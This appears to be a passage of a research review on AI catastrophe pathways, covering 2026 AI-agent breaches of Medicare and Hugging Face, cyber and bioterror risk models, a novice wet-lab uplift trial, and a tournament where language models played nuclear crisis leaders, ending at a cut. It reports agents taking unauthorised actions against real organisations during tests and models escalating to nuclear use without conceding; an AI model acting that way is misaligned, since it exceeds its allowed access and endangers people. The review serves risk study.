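In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

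The delay is more worrying than the damage, because a hospital or power company that could have isolated an affected system within minutes can do nothing about an intrusion it hears of three months later.

The Medicare breach was one of several that year. In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays two reports based on anonymous sources. Reuters reported that OpenAI did not notice the breach until after the FBI knew about it, and Bloomberg reported that the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks.

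The AI Security Institute (AISI) had an accident of its own on 28 July. According to its *Incident Report*, staff had set agents a security challenge 122 times, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. In 10 runs (about 8%), an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. When the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in November, it gave the model no internet access.

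None of these incidents came close to a disaster, but they matter for the pathway because they show that a break-in can happen without anyone intending it. The summer's cases also involved models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, and in most of them the models got in by basic means (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An agent that stumbles into a system with no plan to damage it could still change or delete something it doesn't understand, and the harm would depend on what the system controlled. Curi's planners take this possibility seriously, and their scenarios include a swarm of agents that escapes from a company's internal tests.

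### How far damage can spread

Two events in which AI had no significant part show how a fault on one network becomes a problem for the world.

On 27 June 2017, destructive software known as NotPetya began wiping computers in Ukraine. It hit banks, power companies, airports and government offices, and within hours it had spread to firms around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. In February 2018, the White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) gives an estimate of more than $10 billion in damage, confirmed to him by Tom Bossert, the president's former homeland security adviser. When the US Justice Department charged six Russian officers in 2020, it said that just three victims, including a Pennsylvania health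 system with two hospitals, had lost nearly $1 billion.

The Danish shipping company Maersk, which carried close to a fifth of the world's container trade, lost almost its entire computer network. Its chairman later said that staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, while other employees moved cargo by hand and kept volumes at about 80% of normal. Maersk had dozens of copies of a vital set of records, but they were all connected to the same network. Greenberg reports that the only copy to survive was in Ghana, where a power cut had luckily disconnected it before the attack.

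The second event was a mistake. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, the company that later investigated the South Korean breaches, sent out a faulty update to its own security software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, less than 1% of those in use. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the crashed computers could not restart normally, and staff had to repair many of them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some emergency call centres lost their systems. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

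According to CrowdStrike's first review of the failure, a program that checks such updates had a bug and let the faulty one through. The company released the update because it trusted that program and because earlier updates had worked. Staff at US Central Command similarly trusted Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

| Event | Estimated loss | How many such events make $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
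| NotPetya (2017) | $10 billion | 100 |
| CrowdStrike outage (2024) | $5.4 billion, large US companies only | 185 |
| Binance theft (2026) | $6.3 billion | 159 |

The table is a reason for caution about any claim that a large-scale crisis is imminent. The worst cyberattack on record caused about a hundredth of the financial harm that the definition requires. To meet it, an attack would have to last much longer or hit services on which far more of the economy depends. In *Business Blackout* (2015), Lloyd's of London and researchers at Cambridge modelled one such attack, which cut power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States. They estimated a cost of $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. In 2023 Lloyd's put the global cost of a hypothetical attack on payment systems at $3.5 trillion over five years. Lloyd's sells insurance against such events,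 and both figures depend on assumptions about how long recovery would take.

Real recoveries have often been quicker. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. This safeguard depends on engineers who know manual operation and equipment that still allows it, and both become rarer as companies automate.

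A large-scale crisis can also mean losing essential services in several countries, and the precedents come much closer to that. The CrowdStrike outage disrupted hospitals, airports and banks on several continents in one morning. It ended soon because it was an accident, so the company was eager to explain the cause and no one was working against the repairs. An attacker could keep causing new faults while staff fixed the earlier ones. A disruption of essential services in several countries for days or weeks is plausible, because each step has a precedent or good experimental support. A trillion-dollar loss would need some further failure, such as the destruction of equipment that takes months to replace, and neither NotPetya nor the CrowdStrike outage is a precedent for that.

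### A risk model for AI-assisted attacks

Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, tried to put numbers on part of this pathway in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025). They built nine risk models, each for a different kind of attack. All nine share a simple structure:

Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

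To work out an attack's chance of success, the researchers split it into stages, using a public catalogue of how attackers behave, and estimated how likely an attacker was to get through each one. They then estimated every quantity again for attackers with AI. The uplift is the difference between the two sets of estimates.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected harm is 10 × 20 × 0.05 × $5 million, or $50 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups to 15, the attempts per group to 30 and the chance of success to 8%. The expected harm rises to $180 million a year. No single quantity grew by more than 60%, but the total more than tripled. Most of the increase comes from more people trying more often, which people can miss if they only discuss whether AI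 makes hackers "better".

The real inputs came from judgement because no one has reliable counts of how many groups attempt each kind of attack, let alone how many would with a better AI model. Barrett and colleagues asked security experts for estimates in a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's reasoning anonymously and revise their answers. They also had language models play the part of experts. Both groups started from an AI system's scores on two tests and judged what a given score would mean for each quantity in the risk model. The tests were Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses weaknesses in real software for which companies had paid rewards.

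Each estimate was a range. A computer drew a random value from each range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible harms, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The researchers found that AI helped attackers across their models. In some cases it made attacks more successful, and in others it let attackers work faster or choose from more targets.

The range has to be wide because multiplying uncertain quantities also multiplies their errors. In the invented example, suppose each of the four quantities could be three times too high or three times too low. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel out, and the result could be about nine times too high or too low. The estimate of $180 million then becomes a range from $20 million to $1.6 billion. If all the errors are in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 81. That could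 easily happen, since experts who overrate AI in one stage of an attack are likely to overrate it in the next, and simulated experts that run on similar language models may share blind spots.

The model is more useful for comparisons. Even someone who distrusts every figure can use it to examine which quantity affects the result most and to compare safeguards. In the formula, a safeguard that halves the number of attempts has the same effect as one that halves the harm per success, but one may be far cheaper.

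SaferAI's risk model has two weaknesses. First, a score on a set of puzzles can't rise above 100%, so it stops registering progress just when AI models begin to break into whole networks unaided. The scale needs harder tests, such as Zero Energy, and the experts would have to make their judgements again. Second, the formula uses one quantity, the harm per successful attack, to account for all the variation. NotPetya was a single attack, and a handful of victims suffered a large part of the damage. When a few extreme events account for most of the losses, a risk model that describes typical attacks well can still be badly wrong about the total. SaferAI's work is better suited to the growing burden of AI-assisted crime than to the single catastrophic attack that the companies rehearse.

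### What defenders gain

An AI model that can help an attacker find weaknesses in a network can also help the network's owner find them. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter calling for a global effort to strengthen cyber defences while there was still a "limited window" (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). They argued that AI could now repair weaknesses that had built up for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Many of the signatories sell the systems they recommend, but some people who don't sell them also support the claim.

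Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of weaknesses in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports these figures and Horne's warning that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on an enormous scale.

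For some months the defenders seemed to be ahead. Software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer, and in September Martin reported that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks.

Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, thinks attackers have the advantage because they can use AI more freely. An attacker doesn't care if an AI agent breaks something on someone else's network, but a hospital has to be very careful about letting one change its own. His argument is persuasive for old and essential systems, but weaker for large technology companies, which can test and install fixes quickly.

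The NotPetya attack supports Chismon's view. More than three months before it, Microsoft had released a fix for one of the weaknesses NotPetya exploited, but many victims had not installed it on all their computers. The bottleneck was installing fixes, and AI that finds more weaknesses adds to the number waiting to be installed. A water company with two computer specialists may gain little from a thousand new fixes a month unless someone else installs them.

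Automatic updates are the obvious remedy, but they can also spread mistakes quickly. In 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update so fast that few customers had a chance to refuse it. If AI shortens the time between the discovery of a weakness and the first attack from weeks to hours, companies will feel pressure to send out fixes with less testing. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of computers. This limits the damage from a faulty update, but it leaves the last customers to receive a fix exposed to attackers for longer.

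## An AI-assisted epidemic: expert forecasts and a laboratory trial

Terrorists killed only nine people with biological weapons between 1970 and 2019, according to a count cited in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). The usual explanation for the low number is that such weapons are hard to make, which also discourages people from trying.

AI could weaken that barrier if it taught laboratory skills to people who lack them. The remaining path to mass deaths has fewer steps than it would in a cyberattack. A single release of a virus that spreads easily from person to person could kill more than 100,000 people, whereas a cyberattack would need failures to spread from one network to another.

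Researchers have assessed this pathway with a survey of forecasts, a risk model and a randomized laboratory trial. The trial covered only one step of the pathway, but forecasters had made predictions about its result, so it also tested their judgement.

### Early estimates

In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND published an experiment in which small teams planned a fictional biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had an AI model. Judges scored the plans on a nine-point scale, and the internet-only teams averaged 3.5. Teams with one AI model scored slightly higher and teams with another scored slightly lower, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment tested planning on paper with AI models from 2023, so it is weak evidence about laboratory skill or later models.

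Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which produced the extinction estimates for AI, also estimated the risk from engineered pathogens. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from such a pathogen at 0.8%, and biological risk experts at 3%. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Only seven of the biological risk experts completed the final survey.

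The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Despite the experts' 3% estimate, their median forecast was that no biological weapon would kill 100,000 people by 2050. The superforecasters, who were less worried about catastrophe, expected 0.19 such attacks by then, which implies a chance of roughly 0.7% a year. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular pathways. Nobody can examine the arguments behind the catastrophe estimates, because the organisers sensibly asked for them without written reasons, which they feared would give someone dangerous ideas.

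### The 2025 survey

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked a narrower question about large language models (LLMs) in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

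The participants then considered 13 hypothetical advances in AI. In one, an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. The median expert thought this would raise the annual risk to 1.5%, and the forecasts for several other advances were similar. The chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade is about 3% at a constant annual risk of 0.3%, and about 14% at 1.5%.

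Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute thinks AI had probably also met another of the 13 conditions, which was strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

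Taken literally, the survey therefore implies that the risk had already risen to 1.5%. But when the institute later asked 77 forecasters about almost the same event, their median was still 0.3%, although the test result was public by then. The first group may have given the test result too much weight, or the second too little. People may also find an advance more alarming when it is hypothetical than after it has happened and no disaster has followed.

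The survey was more encouraging about safeguards. Suppose AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a dangerous virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that case at 1.25%, but at only 0.4% if two barriers were in place:

- AI companies would have to keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against users who try to trick them into giving dangerous answers.
- The law would have to require sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders.

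The 0.4% estimate is too optimistic for late 2026, because the first barrier is only partly in place. No company can enforce safeguards on an open-weight model that runs on someone else's computer, so protection depends more on the companies that sell genetic material.

### Righetti's model: from test results to expected deaths

Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, wanted to know what an AI model's test results imply about deaths. He asked how much more likely an epidemic would become if a trial showed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus.

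The model covers attacks by "lone wolves", which Righetti defines as one to five people who aren't acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic counts if it kills more than 10,000 people, a tenth of the number in the survey. The calculation has the same form as SaferAI's model of cyberattacks:

Yearly risk = people × share able to make a virus × share whom nobody stops × share who try × chance that an attack starts an epidemic

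The expected deaths per year equal the yearly risk multiplied by the deaths in a typical epidemic. Righetti made separate estimates for three groups of people. In the AI scenario, AI passes the test with the science graduates and can help them write an attack plan that a panel of security experts considers satisfactory.

| Righetti's central estimates | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | Other people |
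|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a virus, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Able to make a virus, AI scenario | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try each year, AI scenario | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

The annual risk of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 12,000 extra deaths are an average over many possible years. In about 99 years out of 100 there would be no such epidemic, but in the remaining year it could kill an enormous number of people.

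Dividing the 12,000 extra deaths a year by the extra annual risk of 0.0085 gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Righetti assumes an average of 2.5 million. The two numbers differ because the headline results are medians from thousands of simulated outcomes, and a few extremely deadly outcomes raise an average much more than a median. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the extra risk would mean about 21,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000.

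The weakest assumption is how many people would attempt an attack. At a rate of 0.03 per million, 20 million graduates would include fewer than one person a year who would attempt one if able to. No survey can measure a rate that low. Righetti also assumes that the rate doubles among both graduates and other people once AI makes success more likely. This is reasonable, but removing the doubling cuts the increase in risk almost in half under the central estimates.

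The effects of ability and willingness also multiply. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

The average death toll of an epidemic depends heavily on very rare events. Most of the sources Righetti compares imply averages of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but these fall to between 400,000 and 1.1 million when epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are excluded. Righetti considers the model's evidence weakest on motivation and on whether a virus would spread, and strongest on population sizes and epidemic severity.

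The estimates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges in the AI scenario of 0.15% to 13% for the annual risk and 1,200 to 305,000 for expected deaths. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year, which is half of Righetti's increase. Their broad agreement with Righetti is weaker support than independent estimates would be, because they had read Righetti's reasoning and figures first.

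The model is useful for locating the disagreement. With the central estimates, biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, although they are by far the smallest group. In the AI scenario, science graduates account for about 60% of the risk. Someone who doubts that AI can turn graduates into competent virologists should therefore reject most of the estimated increase in risk, and an experiment can address that doubt.

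### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran such an experiment in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people from the Boston area with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

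The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Three core tasks represented the main work of making a virus, and the researchers chose a harmless virus for them. Participants received safety training but no scientific instruction. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The scientists who graded the results did not know which participants had used AI.

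Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks. If two more AI users had succeeded, their group would have had the higher completion rate. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

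The AI group did better on other measurements. It had higher success rates in four of the five tasks; in one, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. It also had higher completion rates for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that AI helped a little, but it deserves less weight than the main comparison because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

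The trial was too small to reliably detect a modest effect on complete success. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

The trial's main comparison cannot quite rule out the increase of ten percentage points that Righetti's model assumes. At the upper end of the uncertainty, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, although the combined analysis makes an effect that large unlikely. Righetti's threshold is also harder to meet, because it requires novices to carry out the whole process with a more difficult virus. The summer 2025 models probably fell well short of it.

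A real attacker would face some obstacles that the participants did not. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. These conditions probably helped both groups, so they inflate the success rates more than they distort the comparison between the groups.

Other conditions may have made AI look less useful than it was. Participants could not study the tasks at home and had only four hours of training in using AI. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. A determined person with a year to spare might learn to use AI much better. However, participants who used it more did no better on the one task for which the researchers could check this.

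The trial also excluded experienced biologists, who know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Anthropic tested people with biology doctorates in a desk exercise for its 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview. Those with AI averaged 64% of the available marks for their plans, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, but graders judged none of the plans fully workable. This is some evidence that AI helps trained people more than novices. But the exercise did not include the laboratory work that the novices struggled with, and the biologists already had more of the necessary skills.

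### What the forecasters had expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's main result before seeing it.

| Median prediction of complete success | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
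| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, who may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner.

The virologists badly overrated novices, but they may have judged AI's contribution better than anyone else. Their predictions imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, whereas the superforecasters' predictions imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks. Because there were only 17 virologists and one trial, neither comparison is strong evidence about which kind of expertise is better.

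Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and re-estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

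These changes are small compared with the original disagreement. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters gave a risk of 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Their views moved closer together in the second round, but by then they had seen one another's estimates as well as the trial result, so some of this agreement may reflect social influence rather than evidence.

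Parry and colleagues also asked how a more alarming trial would change the estimates:

| Imagined success rate with AI in a repeat trial | Median annual risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The forecasters therefore think a fivefold rise in novices' success would roughly double the risk. They evidently expect the other barriers, such as the rarity of people who want to cause an epidemic, to keep preventing most attacks.

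Righetti's model seems much more sensitive, since an increase of only ten percentage points in graduates' success multiplies the risk by seven. Part of the difference is that the forecasters' baseline includes laboratory accidents, which would happen whether or not novices had AI, so the same added danger is a smaller proportional increase. In absolute terms, Righetti's scenario adds about 0.9 percentage points to the annual risk, and the imagined 25% result adds 0.4. Righetti also counts smaller epidemics and assumes that AI helps with planning as well as laboratory work. After allowing for these differences, the two methods disagree by perhaps a factor of two or three, which is modest given that individual experts differ by a factor of hundreds.

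The forecasters' collective record gives little reason to trust their predictions for the next few years. In the first survey, they expected AI to reach the virologists' test score at least five years later than it did. In the second, they expected AI to help novices far more than it did. After they learned the trial result, their median prediction for a repeat was a 7% success rate with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected for one surprising result.

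### Why AI helped so little

Many biologists believe that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily put into words. If a lack of it held the novices back, better chatbots might make little difference. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone perform a delicate procedure helps more than reading a description of it. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users also lost confidence in AI, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

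Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a different explanation. Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice.

Their best evidence comes from one core task, which required a decision at the computer before the hands-on work. The original analysis suggested that 56 AI users had made the decision correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But according to the notebooks, only 29 had used a correct approach in their final attempt, so the success rate among those who did was up to 41%.

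If everyone who reached the decision had received correct advice and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right approach despite bad advice may also have been more skilled with their hands. But it shows how much the trial's result could depend on errors that AI developers can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and they expect future trials to find more uplift.

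This reanalysis is the strongest reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models. However, it does not explain the results on the other core tasks, and a participant had to complete all three. It is also a study of advice, so only another laboratory trial can establish how many more novices would succeed with better advice.

### Repeat trials and the companies' thresholds

Righetti worked on the trial, the 2025 survey and the risk model, so the three assessments are less independent than they look. The trial's result contradicted most experts' expectations, which counts against the idea that its designers steered it towards an alarming result. One of its funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body whose members are leading AI companies that would benefit from a reassuring result. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers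 registered their main measure in advance.

In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Righetti called for trials of this kind about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for the AI industry. Time is a greater difficulty, since four people spent more than a year on the project and AI companies launched four new leading models while the trial was running. The paper appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session, so the models it tested were already old.

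Active Site has committed to repeating the trial. The AI company Reflection has started its own laboratory trials, but its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes them as at an early stage. The report does include results from a small desk exercise, in which plans that novices wrote with help from Reflection's Beam model scored lower than plans written with help from Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

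The exercise addresses a narrower question than the 2025 trial. Comparing one AI model with another can show whether Beam adds to the danger from a model that people can already use, but not whether either model is more helpful than the internet. If every company compared its models with its rivals' latest, the risk could rise steadily without any single release appearing to raise it. Reflection also acknowledges that the exercise did not measure practical skill or test whether any plan would work.

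Without new laboratory results, companies judge for themselves when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people with basic scientific training. A month later, the trial participants used models from the same series with the filters off, and they were not significantly more likely to succeed completely.

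Anthropic's caution was still justified. It had to decide before anyone knew the result, and although filters sometimes refuse legitimate questions from scientists, an unnecessary safeguard does much less harm than a missing one. Righetti argues in the METR post that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because reliable filters take months to build.

By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a higher threshold, which concerns help with new types. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that Anthropic's tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump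 in ability.

The novice trial provides no evidence about the higher threshold, because inventing a weapon is a task for experts. Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, success at original research is hard to define, and the research needs closer oversight because its results could be dangerous.

Righetti's proposed schedule also works only if a company can respond to a bad result. A company can tighten the filters on a model that runs on its own servers, and a few months of higher risk before it does so may be tolerable. It can't tighten the filters on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the trial of such a model would have to finish before the release.

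## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have to rely on history, theory and war games to study how a nuclear war between nuclear-armed states might start. No such war has ever happened, and they can't stage a safe version of one in the way that scientists could use a harmless virus to study one step towards an epidemic.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, describes a tournament in which three AI models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers and escalated readily. Nobody proposes to let such models launch missiles, but a government in a crisis might ask one for advice, follow its recommendation to escalate, and provoke its opponent to respond in kind. The tournament provides evidence about what a model might recommend, but not about whether a government would follow it.

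In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Samuel Martin ranks war as the biggest threat among the ways people could misuse very powerful AI. Martin counts as misuse any catastrophe that comes mainly from human decisions, including a war that starts because an automated system miscalculates. The ranking is rough, because Martin scored each scenario from one to ten by intuition, and the researchers in the 2019 survey behind the report had a median confidence in their own answers of only two out of seven.

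### What wargames are for

Armed forces use wargames to train people and answer questions. Players take the roles of leaders or commanders, make decisions with incomplete information, and explain their reasoning afterwards. According to *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), how and why players decide matters as much as what they decide. For example, a game might show which intelligence reports a team ignores under pressure.

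A wargame that people play once or twice cannot show how likely any outcome is. Repeating it is hard because experts have limited time and each group brings its own habits. League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that AI models can play hundreds of games in hours. But playing more games does not remove a bias that the model has in every game.

### Payne's tournament

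Payne used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more nuclear weapons, while the other had a much larger army and a leader inclined to take risks. Nine games had no deadline within the story and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

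Each turn had three phases. In the reflection phase, a model assessed the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility. In the forecast phase, it predicted the opponent's next move. In the decision phase, it announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides acted at the same time, so neither could see the other's action before choosing its own.

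The models chose from 30 actions on an escalation ladder that Payne adapted from the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Eight actions were concessions, one was a return to the starting position, and eleven were forms of non-nuclear pressure, from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war. The top ten were nuclear. Payne numbered the actions for analysis but showed the models only written descriptions.

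| Rung | Nuclear action |
|---|---|
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 175 | Move tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons forward |
| 250 | Set off a nuclear weapon as a demonstration |
| 350 | Threaten the opponent's forces |
| 450 | Strike a military target |
| 575 | Strike a military base in the opponent's homeland |
| 725 | Strike several targets |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
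| 950 | Give a final warning |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

The side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' rungs was larger. A lead of five points won the game outright.

### What "95%" refers to

In Payne's paper, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats, in 95% of the games. At least one side reached rung 450 or higher, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, in the same share of games. In 76%, at least one side reached rung 850 or higher, the level of strategic threats. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) puts the signalling figure in its headline and quotes Payne on tactical use further down. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports the figure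 for tactical use.

The 95% figure is 20 of the 21 games. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond rung 125.

The figure of 20 games may slightly overstate how many included a nuclear strike. Rungs 850 and 950 are threats, but they count towards the total because they are above 450. Payne notes three occasions when a state made a strategic threat without the full territorial effect, which under the rules means neither side had used a nuclear weapon yet.

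A result per game also makes nuclear use look more routine than it was. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose rung 450 or higher in at most 11% of its moves. The results for individual models vary too:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached rung 450 or higher | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
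| Reached rung 850 or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out war (1000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without a deadline, it reached rung 450 in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that rung every time and usually won. In one game, Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces, just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack. A safety test with no time pressure could therefore miss how a model behaves in a crisis. But Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines. Two of them described a threat to the state's survival.

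### Threats and concessions

No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game, even when it was losing. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but the mildest move they made was a return to the starting position, which they chose 45 times, or 6.9% of the time.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves. For moves at rung 450 or higher, Payne gives 18% in one part of the paper and 14% in another. The 14% comes from four responses out of 28, and one more would have made it 18%, so the discrepancy is small, but 28 responses are weak evidence. Judging whether nuclear moves deter at all would also require knowing how often opponents de-escalated after non-nuclear moves.

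The scoring rules partly explain this. A side that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose territory, and territory decided the winner. The victory conditions did not include the number of deaths. A state could even win by attacking its opponent's cities, as long as the opponent did not launch an all-out attack on the same turn.

The scenarios also discouraged concessions. According to one, "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation", and according to another, backing down would cause allies to defect. A person who took those instructions literally might also refuse to concede.

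### Accidents that only escalate

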